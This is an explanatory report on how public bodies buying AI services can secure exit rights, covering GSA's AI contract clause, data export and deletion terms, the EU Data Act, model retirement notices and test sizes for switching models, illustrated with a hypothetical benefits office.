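According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA's final AI contract clause applies when the government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the LLM. It does not apply if the contractor uses an LLM only in its own internal systems. The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including terms a user accepts by clicking a button. A contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours.

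Precedence over click-through terms helps a buyer who wants to leave, because otherwise an employee could accept weaker terms just by logging in. The new limit on flow-down is fair to companies that never touch the data, but it may exclude the model's developer if a cloud host runs the model and the developer never receives any claims. The developer still decides when to retire the model, so an office in that position would need the integrator's own promise to pass on retirement notices.

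The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the final version a significant improvement and a stronger foundation for protecting government data (quoted in Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, also saw many improvements but thought parts could still keep technology companies out of the public sector.

### How much bargaining power buyers have

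Even GSA gave up or softened several of its demands, and smaller buyers are in a weaker position. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. The interviewees described some open and responsive vendors, but many more who refused to provide basic information or change their terms. Vendors often justified a refusal by claiming the information was their intellectual property.

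Some of these disputes directly affect a city's ability to leave a vendor. Three interviewees had dealt with vendors that would not give a city access to data collected on its own staff or residents. Six described trouble switching off AI features that vendors had built into software the city depended on. One city that could not reach its vendor found that its contract allowed only five support calls. Cities often did not renegotiate, and several employees regretted terms they had agreed to before problems appeared.

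The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts and spoke to no vendors, so the study cannot show how common such refusals are. Its sample also leaned towards large cities, and small towns may have even less leverage.

It also mattered whether the staff who reviewed AI purchases could block them. One vendor told an IT director, whom the study calls Rebecca, that basic facts about its model's performance were proprietary. Her city required an AI review before any purchase, and she cancelled the deal. In other cities, review staff could not block a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. A pass-or-fail specification helps because it commits the city in advance to rejecting any bid without an exit, however much another department likes the product.

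That protection disappears when a city acquires AI without a tender. Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities most often do so, through routes such as free subscriptions, donations and small purchases on a government card. The buyer then usually accepts the vendor's terms unchanged. In response, three of the cities had set up a separate AI review that could cover free and cheap tools as well as large contracts, although it worked best where every purchase already went through one central system. Before staff connect a free tool to claim files, a benefits office could use such a review to ask how it would stop using the tool.

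Buyers can also gain leverage by choosing carefully whom to ask. A contract worth $1.6 million a year may be important to the integrator but trivial to the model's developer. The office therefore has a good chance of getting documentation, prompts and test cases, which the integrator controls, but little chance of persuading the developer to keep an old model running. CGP (2026), a coalition whose members account for a significant share of sales under GSA contracts, argued to GSA that contractors can be responsible only for what they control. The office should accept that limit, but the integrator can still promise to replace a model that the developer withdraws.

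### What joint purchasing offers

If ten similar offices bought together, they would bring a supplier $16 million a year instead of $1.6 million. They could share the cost of a lawyer and a technical specialist, and would need to negotiate only once. GSA's OneGov programme buys this way on a far larger scale, and its discounts show that buying in volume can lower prices. The discounts are weaker evidence that volume can secure exit terms, which cost a supplier future income.

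In a looser arrangement, known in the US as piggybacking, one government adopts a contract that another has already negotiated. The second buyer saves time, but Johnson and colleagues found that it often adds no terms of its own. If the original contract lacks exit terms, the second buyer then has none either. Small buyers should therefore press for exit terms before the lead buyer signs, or check for them before joining.

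Buyers can use the same wording in separate contracts. The GovAI Coalition, a network that began among US local governments, publishes a vendor questionnaire and a standard contract addendum. Among other things, the addendum requires vendors to deal with AI incidents and let governments monitor performance. Most of the cities in the study planned to use only the parts they cared about most. Shared wording saves drafting time and shows a vendor that other customers want the same terms, but a city negotiating alone still has to persuade the vendor to accept them.

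Joint purchasing also concentrates risk. If ten offices rely on one supplier and it fails, all ten will need a replacement, and people to install it, in the same month. A joint contract with two approved suppliers would reduce that risk, but the offices would lose some of the volume discount.

### Whether strict terms drive bidders away

Companies warned GSA that they might sell to the government through other channels if its terms were too demanding. This is a reasonable concern for any buyer, because each extra duty costs money to meet and some firms will decide that a public contract is not worth the trouble. Fewer bidders would leave the buyer with less choice, even though the tender was meant to prevent dependence. Prices may also rise, and the buyer could end up with a supplier whose main strength is handling paperwork.

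But much of the opposition to GSA's drafts concerned political neutrality, foreign ownership and responsibility for other companies' models. A duty to document integrations and hand over prompts is far easier to meet. It is also too early to tell whether the final version of the clause will deter firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had offers on GSA's list in late November, although some of those deals may predate the clause.

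A bidder that rejects exit terms may also cost more in the long run. Suppose one supplier refuses the portability terms and bids $0.2 million a year less than a rival that accepts them. The office would save $0.6 million over a three-year initial term. But without the terms, the supplier could charge up to $0.9 million more over the next three years before the office would gain by leaving, so the lower bid could cost $0.3 million more over six years. If the discount were $0.4 million a year, the office would save $1.2 million in the initial term and would still save $0.3 million overall if the supplier later charged the full $0.9 million. Accepting weaker terms would then be sensible, provided the office could keep paying claimants if the supplier failed.

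The office can find out how suppliers will react by publishing draft terms before the tender and asking which ones they could not meet, as GSA did on a larger scale. It can also ask each bidder to price the contract with and without the more expensive terms. If most suppliers object to the same sentence, the problem is probably the sentence, whereas an objection from the incumbent alone probably reflects the incumbent's own situation.

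Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar at the University of Bristol, has a more basic objection. He argues in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments are relying on procurement to regulate AI. Public buyers often lack the skills to set technical standards for AI, so they may end up adopting the industry's. They also have a conflict of interest, because they are supposed to restrain a technology they want to use. Model clauses do not solve either problem. The EU's model clauses for AI, for example, leave the buyer to fill in technical annexes and do not cover intellectual property, payment or liability. Sanchez-Graells would prefer mandatory requirements and an independent authority to oversee how the public sector adopts AI.

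Some employees of the US cities asked vendors for accuracy figures but could not tell whether the answers were good, which supports the point about skills. The conflict of interest is less serious for exit terms than for fairness or privacy, where claimants bear most of the harm and the office may be tempted to ignore it. An office that cannot leave its supplier bears the harm itself, and it can test a promised handover by asking another supplier to work from the materials. Even so, the managers who sign a contract may have moved on by the time it ends, and the savings from a cheap bid go to their own budgets. An outside rule that no benefits system may go live without a tested handover would protect the office from the temptation to accept a cheap bid with weak exit terms. It would also bind suppliers that a small office could never persuade.

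## Writing the data export and deletion terms

The benefits office's tender said that another supplier must be able to take over within 120 working days, using a list of materials in an annex. The contract must now specify the format of the exported data, the deadline for exporting it, and when the supplier deletes its own copies. A promise to "return the customer's data" specifies none of these, so a supplier could keep it by sending files that no other system can load.

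### What the system holds

The office knows about the claim files it had before adopting the AI system. The system also creates records as it works, and the office may not notice some of them until it tries to stop using the system. The ownership column below gives common starting positions, which a contract can change. JSON is a plain-text format that most software can read.

| Item | In the benefits office | Who usually owns it | Form in which it can leave |
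|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Claim forms, scanned letters, caseworkers' questions | The office | Original files, each with its claim number |
| Outputs | Draft decisions and summaries | The office, if the contract says so | Text or JSON, with the date and model version |
| Conversation history | Caseworkers' exchanges with the AI | The office, if the contract says so | JSON that keeps the order, the user and the claim |
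| Corrections | Caseworkers' changes to drafts | Often disputed | Draft and final text, linked to each other |
| Labels | Tags such as "income evidence missing" | Whoever created them, unless the contract assigns them | A table, with a definition of each tag |
| Logs | Who approved what, which model ran, which sources it used | Often disputed | Event records with times and user names |
| Knowledge base | Benefit rules and guidance that the AI consults | The office for its own guidance; the supplier or publisher for theirs | Source documents with version dates |
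| Embeddings | Lists of numbers that represent the meaning of passages, so that the AI can find relevant ones | Often unstated | Number files, with the passages and the name of the model that made them |

Embeddings exported without their source text may be useless to a successor system. Each embedding model represents text as numbers in its own way, so a successor that uses a different model cannot search the old embeddings and has to make new ones from the original passages. For a few thousand pages of benefit rules, this costs little if the office has the passages and knows how the supplier divided them up.

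Corrections may be the most valuable item, because they record how experienced caseworkers apply the rules when the AI gets them wrong. They would help a new supplier set up its system and help the office test it. Suppliers want to use them for the same reason. GSA's March 2026 draft clause gave the US government full ownership of corrections, annotations, logs and all other AI inputs and outputs, and left the supplier only its underlying system and base models.

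BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, describes a different commercial norm in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026). It accepts that customers own their data, but says that suppliers generally own custom developments and license them to the customer for the length of the contract. Such a licence would expire just when the office has to run the benefits service without the supplier. If a supplier insists on keeping ownership, the office can ask for a permanent licence that lets it, and any successor it appoints, use the material to run the service.

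The contract also needs a separate clause requiring the vendor to export each item, because ownership alone does not give the office a copy. Without that clause, the office could own years of corrections that it has no practical way to extract.

### How GSA's export wording changed

The March draft of GSA's AI clause required tools that could export all government data, including conversation history, uploaded documents and custom knowledge bases, in open formats such as JSON. The export had to include the schema, which describes what each field contains and how the records connect. A separate system had to be able to import the data and rebuild it accurately and completely, including the connections between records.

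An agency could check that requirement by attempting the rebuild. Suppose the benefits office receives one file of drafts and another of corrections, with nothing to show which correction belongs to which draft. The export would fail the March test even though it contains every record in an open format.

The June draft was less strict. According to Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, it required suppliers to support export in open or standard machine-readable formats and to provide documented export interfaces. It also barred suppliers from imposing proprietary formats or technical restrictions that materially impaired the government's ability to retrieve its data or move it to another service. Under that draft, an office that received the same two unlinked files would have to show that a format or restriction had caused a material problem. The supplier could reply that it had used a standard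 format and handed over all the data.

But the June wording dealt better with slow exports. A supplier that throttles its export interface is imposing a technical restriction, and a tight enough throttle will impair a move. The March draft covered slow exports only through a general ban on creating lock-in. It also barred any proprietary technology that created a dependency on the vendor, which, read literally, could have excluded almost every commercial model.

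BSA still found the June draft too demanding. It argued that users of online software may be unable to export everything in a form that works seamlessly elsewhere, and that a supplier might have to disclose or recreate its own technology to make that possible. It wanted the clause to require only "commercially reasonable efforts" from suppliers, with no duty to hand over source code or model weights, and to acknowledge that the receiving system might need some adaptation.

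BSA is right that an agency cannot expect to take a supplier's whole platform with it, but the link between a draft and its correction is part of the agency's record, not the platform. BSA suggested limiting the duty to government data and separable deliverables that suppliers can export in documented formats, which would cover most of what the benefits office needs. Its "reasonable efforts" wording would do more damage, because a supplier could deliver an incomplete export and argue that completing it would have cost too much.

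The final clause, in force since October, changed what counts as the government's data. Alston & Bird reported that commenters on the June draft had asked GSA to exclude metadata and logs from outputs. The final clause partly met their request. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that outputs no longer include technical information generated at system level, or the supplier's "Background Data". Background Data now includes reference materials and knowledge bases that existed before the contract or that the supplier developed independently of it.

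If the integrator supplied its own library of benefit rules, an agency in the office's position could not count on keeping it after the contract ended. Before signing, the agency should find out which documents in the knowledge base belong to it. Otherwise, it may discover at exit that it will lose access to half of the guidance the AI relies on.

The government's position on logs is better than the exclusion suggests. The final clause defines "Government Usage Context" as records that exist because the government used the AI and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. A log showing that a caseworker overruled a draft should qualify, while a record of server temperature should not. The clause also requires suppliers to provide, through a documented interface, a summary of the AI's recorded actions and the sources it retrieved (Zava,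 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). This requirement covers only steps that the system performs and records.

Between March and June, agencies lost a direct test of completeness but gained a rule against technical obstruction. The final definitions also narrowed the data that any export duty can cover. Before placing an order, an agency should check whether the final clause's portability paragraph includes the March test, and write the test into the order if it doesn't. Buyers outside the federal government can copy both the March test and the June rule into their own contracts.

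### Switching under the EU Data Act

Buyers in the EU have a legal right to switch that does not depend on their bargaining power. The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, has a chapter on moving between "data processing services". These are services that give customers on-demand access to shared, scalable computing, such as cloud hosting and most online software. A hosted AI service will often qualify. The provider's contract must allow the customer to leave in these steps:

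1. **Notice.** The customer tells the provider that it will move to another provider, move to its own machines, or simply have its data erased. The provider cannot demand more than two months' notice.
2. **Transition.** The move then has to happen within 30 calendar days, while the service keeps running and the provider gives reasonable help. If that is technically unfeasible, the provider must say so within 14 working days of the request, give its reasons and propose a longer period of up to seven months. The customer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate.
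3. **Retrieval.** After the transition, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.
4. **Erasure.** The provider then erases the customer's data, provided that the switch has succeeded.

The right covers "exportable data", meaning inputs, outputs and metadata that the customer's use of the service generates, excluding the trade secrets and intellectual property of the provider or other companies. Conversation history should fall within this definition. Embeddings are harder to classify, since the provider's software makes them from the customer's text. The contract must list every category of data that can move and the internal data that cannot, so the office should make sure that embeddings and corrections are listed as data that can move.

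Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge for switching, but no more than it costs them. From that date they may not charge for switching at all, including egress fees. They can still bill for the service itself during the transition, and penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early do not count as switching charges under the Act. If the office left a three-year contract after one year, it might pay nothing to move its data but still owe a penalty. A penalty of half the remaining fees would be $1.6 million.

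Custom-built services are partly exempt, which matters for public-sector AI. The exemption applies where the provider built most of the main features for one customer and does not offer the service widely through its catalogue. Such a provider can keep charging for switching and is excused from some of the technical duties, but it must still follow the rules on notice, transition and retrieval. The integrator's benefits assistant might well qualify. A provider must tell the customer before signature which duties do not apply, so the office should ask every bidder about this and then fix the export fee in the contract, preferably at zero.

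The chapter does not apply to trial versions that a provider supplies only for testing and for a limited period. An office that processes real claims in a free pilot may therefore have no statutory right to export the results.

The cloud host's standard service is clearly within the Act, but the host's customer is the integrator, so the integrator rather than the office holds the right to switch. The office should require the integrator to exercise that right when the office asks.

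In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the chapter as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The changes would exempt smaller firms, and providers that adapted a service to a customer's needs, from most of the switching duties under contracts dated 12 September 2025 or earlier. Sellers of basic infrastructure would not be exempt. The proposal would also expressly allow proportionate early-termination penalties in some fixed-term contracts. The exemptions should matter little to an office that signs now, because its contract will be dated after the cut-off. An office with an older contract should check which text is in force before it relies on the Act, and can ask for the same periods in writing when it next agrees an extension.

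### An export that runs out of time

A 30-day retrieval period can be too short, depending on the number of records and the speed of the export. At 2,000 claims a day and 250 working days a year, the benefits office handles 2.5 million claims in five years. If each claim leaves 24 records, counting documents, drafts, corrections and log entries, the system holds 60 million records.

The supplier's export interface delivers 10 records a second. Running day and night without a fault, it would take about 69 days to export all 60 million records. After 30 days the office has about 26 million. If the supplier then deletes its copy on schedule, the office loses the other 34 million.

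This problem can arise even when everyone acts in good faith and the export is otherwise perfect. The interface would have to deliver at least 23 records a second to finish in 30 days, which would leave no time to check the result. Finishing in 10 days, with 20 left for checking, would require about 70 records a second.

The Data Act's timetable allows enough time for even the slow export if the office starts early. If the office gives two months' notice on 1 March, the notice period ends on 1 May, the transition on 31 May and the retrieval period on 30 June. An export started on 1 March would finish around 9 May, but one started on 31 May, when the retrieval period opens, would run until 8 August. The Act's condition that the switch must have succeeded before erasure might protect the office, but it would have to argue over what "succeeded" means with a supplier waiting to delete the data.

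Copying the records daily during the contract solves most of the problem. The office adds 48,000 records on a working day, which the same slow interface can export in 80 minutes. The final export then has to cover only the last day. A trial export of 10,000 records before signature would also have revealed the speed, since it would have taken 17 minutes at 10 records a second.

### What the EU model clauses cover

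The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) give public buyers ready-made wording on data. The EU's AI Act generally classes a system that helps an authority decide who is eligible for benefits as high-risk, so these clauses would suit the office. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also include a light version for other systems and a commentary on how to adapt the wording. According to its own text, the high-risk version is a working document, not an official position, and the buyer is responsible for its use.

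The clauses divide data sets by origin. The public body owns those it supplies and those the parties create or collect under the contract, including versions the supplier has cleaned or labelled. The supplier must hand over the latest version on first request, in a common file format that the public body chooses. It must also destroy its copies on request and provide evidence of this if asked. When the contract ends, the supplier must give the public body any logs it controls without delay. The supplier receives no extra fee for this work unless the parties agree on one.

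The supplier keeps its rights in its own data sets and those of third parties, but has to hand these over too unless an annex says otherwise. This default favours the buyer, but many suppliers will use the annex to reverse it. The buyer or another company has the right to use such data to develop the system further only if the buyer selects the optional wording that grants it. Without that wording, the buyer could hold the data but be unable to let a successor work with it.

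A bigger weakness is the definition of "Data Sets", which covers data used in developing the AI system. The system processes the 2,000 claims that arrive each day, but the supplier might never use them for development. The supplier could then argue that the claims, drafts and corrections fall outside the handover duty. The office should extend the definition to all data that the system receives or produces in operation.

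The clauses form a schedule to a main agreement, which has to set out most of the procedure for leaving. The agreement should set a minimum export speed and a deadline in days, because the parties could dispute what "without delay" means. It also needs to cover embeddings and prompts, and to specify how the office will test what it receives.

### Export, reload, then delete

An office can recover from almost any mistake in an export as long as the supplier still has the original data, so the contract should make deletion depend on a successful reload of the exported data rather than on a date.

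The final GSA clause instead makes deletion the default. Zava reports that when the contract closes, the supplier must permanently delete the government's data and custom developments, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Fine-tuned weights come from training a model further for the customer, and caches are temporary copies. The supplier must also document the deletion. Deleting all of this protects privacy well, since claimants' details can survive in any of these places. But an agency that forgets to send the written direction could lose an index that took months to tune, even though the supplier followed the contract.

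GSA's March draft had a similar default, along with a mismatch between its deletion and export duties that other buyers should avoid copying. The deletion duty covered all custom developments, but the export duty covered only one kind, custom knowledge bases. The contractor could therefore have had to delete a fine-tuned model without having to export it. The simplest safeguard is to use one list for both duties and to put the written direction in the contract at signature, so that nobody has to remember it years later.

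The benefits office could use wording like this:

| Step | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Export | The Supplier shall export all Annex A data within 10 days of a request, in the formats listed there, with a schema and a count of the records in each category. |
| Speed | The Supplier shall not limit any export to fewer than 100 records a second. |
| Reload | The Office may load the export into a system that the Supplier does not control. If the export fails an agreed test, the Supplier shall correct it within 5 working days at its own cost. |
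| Deletion | The Supplier shall keep its copies until the Office confirms in writing that the export has passed. It shall then delete them within 30 days and give the Office a record of what it deleted. |
| Time limit | If the Office neither confirms the export nor reports a failure within 90 days of receiving it, the Supplier may delete its copies after a further 20 working days' written notice. |

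At 100 records a second, exporting the 60 million records takes about seven days, which fits within the 10 days. The supplier may ask who pays for storage while the office runs its tests. If the records average 200 kilobytes, they fill 12 terabytes, which costs a few hundred dollars a month at typical cloud prices. Privacy is a better reason than cost to set a time limit, because every extra month leaves sensitive claims on the systems of a company that no longer needs them. While the supplier still holds the data, it should lock it against any other use.

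The agreed tests should start with a count of the claims: if the supplier's system holds 2.5 million, the new one should too. Checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, will show whether any file changed during the transfer. Next, software should follow every link to confirm that each correction leads to a draft and each draft to a claim. The unlinked files described earlier would pass the count and the checksums but fail this test.

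Some faults, such as a scanned letter attached to the wrong claimant, appear only when a person reads the records. The office cannot read 2.5 million claims, so it checks a random sample. If it checks 300 claims and finds no faults, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all claims are faulty, which could still mean almost 25,000 faulty claims. A sample of 3,000 with no faults lowers that limit to about 2,500 but takes ten times the effort. The office might use the larger sample for claims still open to appeal and the smaller one for the rest.

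The last test is to use the copy for real work. A caseworker takes 20 refused claims and tries to explain each refusal, as if to an appeal panel, using only the reloaded data. If any explanation depends on a screen in the old supplier's software, the export is incomplete, even if the counts match. The office should run this test while the old system is still on, so that it can see what is missing.

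Deletion is harder to verify than export because the office cannot inspect every disk. BSA asked GSA to let suppliers keep data in security logs, audit records and backups despite the duty to delete. The request is partly fair, since suppliers often cannot remove one customer's files from a backup without damaging the rest, and a security team may need old logs to investigate a breach. But an open-ended exception would let claimants' records stay in backups for years. The contract can allow backups to expire on their normal cycle, capped at perhaps 90 days, and forbid the supplier from restoring the office's data from them.

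Zava advises buyers to ask for the format of the deletion record before signing, and to check that it covers tuned models, embeddings, indexes and caches as well as uploaded files. The office should also ask for an entry from each company that held its data. The integrator can delete everything on its own machines while the host keeps a backup and the model's developer keeps recent prompts to check for misuse. Unless the integrator has required both companies to delete their copies, they will still hold claimants' details even though the integrator's own record is accurate.

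## Keeping workflows usable when the model changes

Even a perfect data export may not keep a service working if the new supplier uses a different model. Suppose the benefits office changes suppliers, and all 60 million records load into the new system with every correction still linked to its draft. On the first morning, the new model's drafts leave out the paragraph on appeal rights, and the system sends half of all claims to a senior caseworker.

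To recover the service, the office also needs workflow portability, which is the ability to move prompts, settings, integrations, tests and agent procedures to another model or supplier and get acceptable results. (An agent is an AI system that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps.) The office needs this even if it never changes supplier, because developers retire models while contracts are still running.

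### Why an old setup can fail on a new model

People usually arrive at a good prompt through trial and error on one model. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, calls a prompt a "behavioural specification" that another model may interpret differently. A single request may also pass through several prompts. In the benefits assistant, one prompt might sort the claim by type, and others might search the rules, draft the decision and format it for the payments system. If the new model fails at any of these steps, the whole service can fail, so the guide recommends retesting every prompt after the model changes.

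Thresholds can fail less visibly when the model changes. Suppose the model gives each draft a confidence score, and the office sends drafts that score below 80 to a senior caseworker. A more cautious replacement might score a third of its drafts below 80 even though its drafts are just as accurate as the old model's. An overconfident one might give its wrong drafts 95, so no senior caseworker would see them.

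Developers also change the settings and tools that come with a model. The version of Anthropic's interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects requests that set the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. A customer that used a low temperature to keep decisions consistent now has to rely on the prompt instead. Google renamed some of the tools built into its Antigravity agent. For example, the command for listing a folder changed from "list_files" to "list_dir". Google scheduled the old preview version to shut down on 5 October 2026.

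Anything produced by training a model is even harder to move. A soft prompt is a set of learned numbers used in place of written instructions. *Don't Start Over* (2026) explains that soft prompts become incompatible when the model changes, and proposes training a converter for them. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same day as their base model. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs on its self-serve platform.

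Caseworkers adapt to a model too. After two years, they may know that it tends to overlook a partner's income. If the new model gets that right but misreads the dates on tenancy agreements, they will check the wrong thing. No export contains this knowledge, but staff can learn from test results what the new model gets wrong before they start using it.

### Experiments on moving prompts and agents

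Recent experiments suggest that moving a workflow to another model often changes average performance by only a few percentage points, but that some moves go much worse than others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned a prompt for each of several models and tried it on the others, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy averaged 1.4% lower than with the receiving model's original prompt, but almost one answer in ten changed. At that rate, about 190 of the office's 2,000 daily claims would get a different answer while its accuracy figure barely changed.

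*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measures how often agents follow their rules after pressure to break them, and how that changes when the agents are moved between three models. Without a swap, each model complied at least 93% of the time. Swapping models raised or lowered compliance by 0.7, 2.5 or 3.3 percentage points, depending on the pair, and the smallest difference could be due to chance.

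Some prompts transfer between models much better than others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 49 cases in which a prompt tuned on chess puzzles for one model was run on another. Results improved in 31 cases, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt tuned for a model called Jev improved results on all seven other models. Flash Lite gained the most of any model from its own prompt, but that prompt worsened results on five others. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on one model usually beat the original prompts on two other models, though by less than on the model they were tuned on, and sometimes did worse.

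A larger model does not necessarily produce more portable prompts. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts to the minimum that one model needed, then ran each ten times on other models. With randomness turned off, prompts cut for a small Gemma model scored an average of 96.7% on five other models. Prompts cut for a Qwen model eight times as large were less portable.

Written procedures can keep much of their value when the model changes. In *SkillSmith* (2026), a reusable set of instructions for an agent, called a "skill", raised one model's pass rate on simulated everyday apps from 36.3% to 78.6%. The same skill, unchanged, raised a second model's rate from 17.9% to 66.1% and a third's from 3.1% to 23.2%. The skill was worth keeping in every case, but the third model's pass rate was still too low to run a service.

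Old conversations can affect a new model as well. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) tested this by swapping the model between an agent's sessions and giving the new one its predecessor's history. Weaker models generally did better with a stronger model's history than with their own. The new models' behaviour also shifted in ways that suggest they picked up habits from the old ones, though the experiment did not show that this caused the change in performance. The office should export its conversation history and test any new model with it attached, in case bad habits carry over.

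None of these experiments involved deciding benefit claims, though the two business migrations described earlier are a closer match. At Verint, Casey and colleagues tried rewriting the old prompt by hand, with an Amazon tool and with automatic optimisation, but none of these clearly beat the original. One model that kept breaking the required output format began to follow it once the prompt included examples. Tripathi and colleagues took a couple of months over their first migration, but later cut this to a couple of weeks with a fixed routine. They ran the tests, rewrote the prompts that failed, repeated this until everything passed, and then checked the normal workload. The benefits office could use the same routine, but only if it has the tests.

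### What GSA's clause requires when a model changes

Zava describes the model-change terms in the final version of GSA's AI clause. They depend on who makes the change:

| Situation | Contractor's duty | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor replaces a model | Make reasonable efforts to provide the successor and its documentation alongside the old model, for at least 30 days for a major version or 15 for a minor one | Access is not guaranteed |
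| A change makes the service materially worse or weakens its safeguards | Notify the government within seven days of identifying the change, and describe its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm found | The notice may come after the damage |
| The government wants to run its own automated tests | Make best efforts to provide tools for testing the system as its users have it | The March draft required the tools outright |
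| A third party retires the model | Pass on the notice within five business days, and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available | No minimum test period |

GSA's March draft set a test period of 30 days for a major model change and 15 days for a minor one, and those periods have not changed since. The draft defined neither "major" nor "minor", so a supplier could halve the test period by calling a new model minor. Even a minor version change can break a prompt, so a buyer should ask for 30 days for any change of model.

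The seven-day notice depends on the contractor detecting the problem, and a contractor that never measures quality may have nothing to report. Suppose a change adds 40 bad drafts a day at the benefits office. If the integrator takes a month to detect the problem and another week to report it, caseworkers will have received more than 1,000 extra bad drafts.

The right to test matters more, because the office can use it without waiting for a notice. The March draft also treated the tests as the government's confidential data, which is worth copying because a supplier that knows the test cases can adjust its prompts to pass them. According to Will, the final clause also lets the government suspend use of the model at any time. But if the benefits office suspended its AI, its backlog would grow by 1,200 claims a day, so using that right would rarely be practical.

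The weaker duty for third-party retirements, an exception the March draft did not have, would apply to many agencies that buy through an integrator. The change fits CGP's argument about the limits of a contractor's control. But an integrator can still choose a host that gives longer notice, track retirement dates and keep a second model ready, and the office should require all three.

### How much notice buyers get

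Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, giving exactly the 60 days' notice it promises, over a period that includes the winter holidays. On 14 October, OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half its usual minimum for general models, and did not give a reason on its page. A customer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, so the office could ask its integrator to get a price for that in advance.

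A host can withdraw a model long before its developer does. In *Scheduled for Retirement*, the German company T-Systems lists 30 November 2026 as the last day for Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on its AI service, but Anthropic says it will keep all three until at least June 2027. The cloud host DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice as standard, though it may follow the developer's timetable for models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

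Products built on a model can also drop it before its developer retires it. GitHub (2026) gave users of its Copilot coding assistant about a month's notice that it would drop Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1 September, three months before Anthropic retired it. Retirement information can be inconsistent even within one company. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer asked why one Google service listed no shutdown date for the model while another listed 20 October 2026.

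If the integrator takes the full five business days to pass on a notice, the office loses a week. The table shows what remains for fixing prompts and training staff after a 30-day test:

| Original notice | Left when the office hears | Left after a 30-day test |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | None; 23 days short |
| 32 days | 25 days | None; 5 days short |
| 60 days | 53 days | 23 days |
| 92 days | 85 days | 55 days |
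| 6 months | About 176 days | About 146 days |

Sixty days' notice would give the office barely enough time for a couple of weeks of repairs, as in Tripathi and colleagues' later migrations, but not enough for a first attempt that took a couple of months.

Many software teams miss these deadlines. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) matched 5,139 code changes on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to official retirement notices from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim estimates that developers made 82% of the moves away from retired models after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days late. If the benefits office had no AI for that long, its backlog would grow by more than 32,000 claims.

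Developers tended to act earlier when they had longer notice. They were late in 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and in 13% of moves away from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year. Notice may not explain the whole gap, because leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged developers to plan. The figures also come from public code, including projects that few people use, and a public body with a paid integrator should do better. Reviewers who read a sample of the late changes classed 40% as repairs to a live service and 45% as apparently planned work with no mention of breakage.

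Even so, two of Kim's findings apply directly to the office. About 8% of moves involved a silent failure, in which the software hid the error. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A benefits system that failed this way might find no problem with any claim. Kim also found that only 8% of moves went to a different provider. Switching providers when a model is retired should take relatively little extra work, because the office has to test a new model anyway, but most developers took another model from the same company.

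### How many cases a test needs

Suppose caseworkers accept 95% of the old model's drafts, and the office wants to know whether the new model's rate has fallen to 93%. Such a fall would mean 40 more unacceptable drafts a day. The number of cases needed for each model is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.95 and p₂ is 0.93. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the models are equally good, the test will show a difference only one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. The result is about 2,200 cases per model.

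Grading both sets takes about 220 hours at three minutes per item. A 15-day window contains about 11 working days, or roughly 80 hours per person, so the office would need three full-time reviewers. They would cost about $12,000, and other claims would wait while they worked. With a 30-day window, the office would need about half as many reviewers at a time.

A reviewer can realistically check a draft in three minutes only if they already have the right answer, because deciding a claim without AI takes more than 20 minutes. The office therefore has to prepare its test cases before it receives any notice that the model will be retired.

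Several methods can reduce the work:

- **Start small.** About 140 cases per model are enough to detect a fall from 95% to 85%. Two reviewers can grade them in a day, and if the new model fails, the office doesn't need the longer test.
- **Use the same claims for both models.** Comparing results claim by claim removes the differences between easy and hard claims. If only 6% of claims get an acceptable draft from one model but not the other, about 1,200 claims are enough, and grading takes 120 hours.
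- **Grade the old model in advance.** If caseworkers have already graded the old model's drafts on those claims, they need to grade only the new model's.

Another AI model can also do some of the grading, but it makes mistakes. Casey and colleagues checked their automatic graders against human judgments of 146 answers. On Verint's own questions, the best grader accepted 90.5% of the correct answers, but also 37.5% of the wrong ones. With such a grader, a two-point fall would look like a fall of about one point, and the office would need around 15,000 cases per model to detect it. It receives that many claims in eight working days, and grading them would take little staff time. However, the 37.5% figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from 19% to 58%. Automatic grading is good for finding obvious failures quickly, but caseworkers should make the final judgment.

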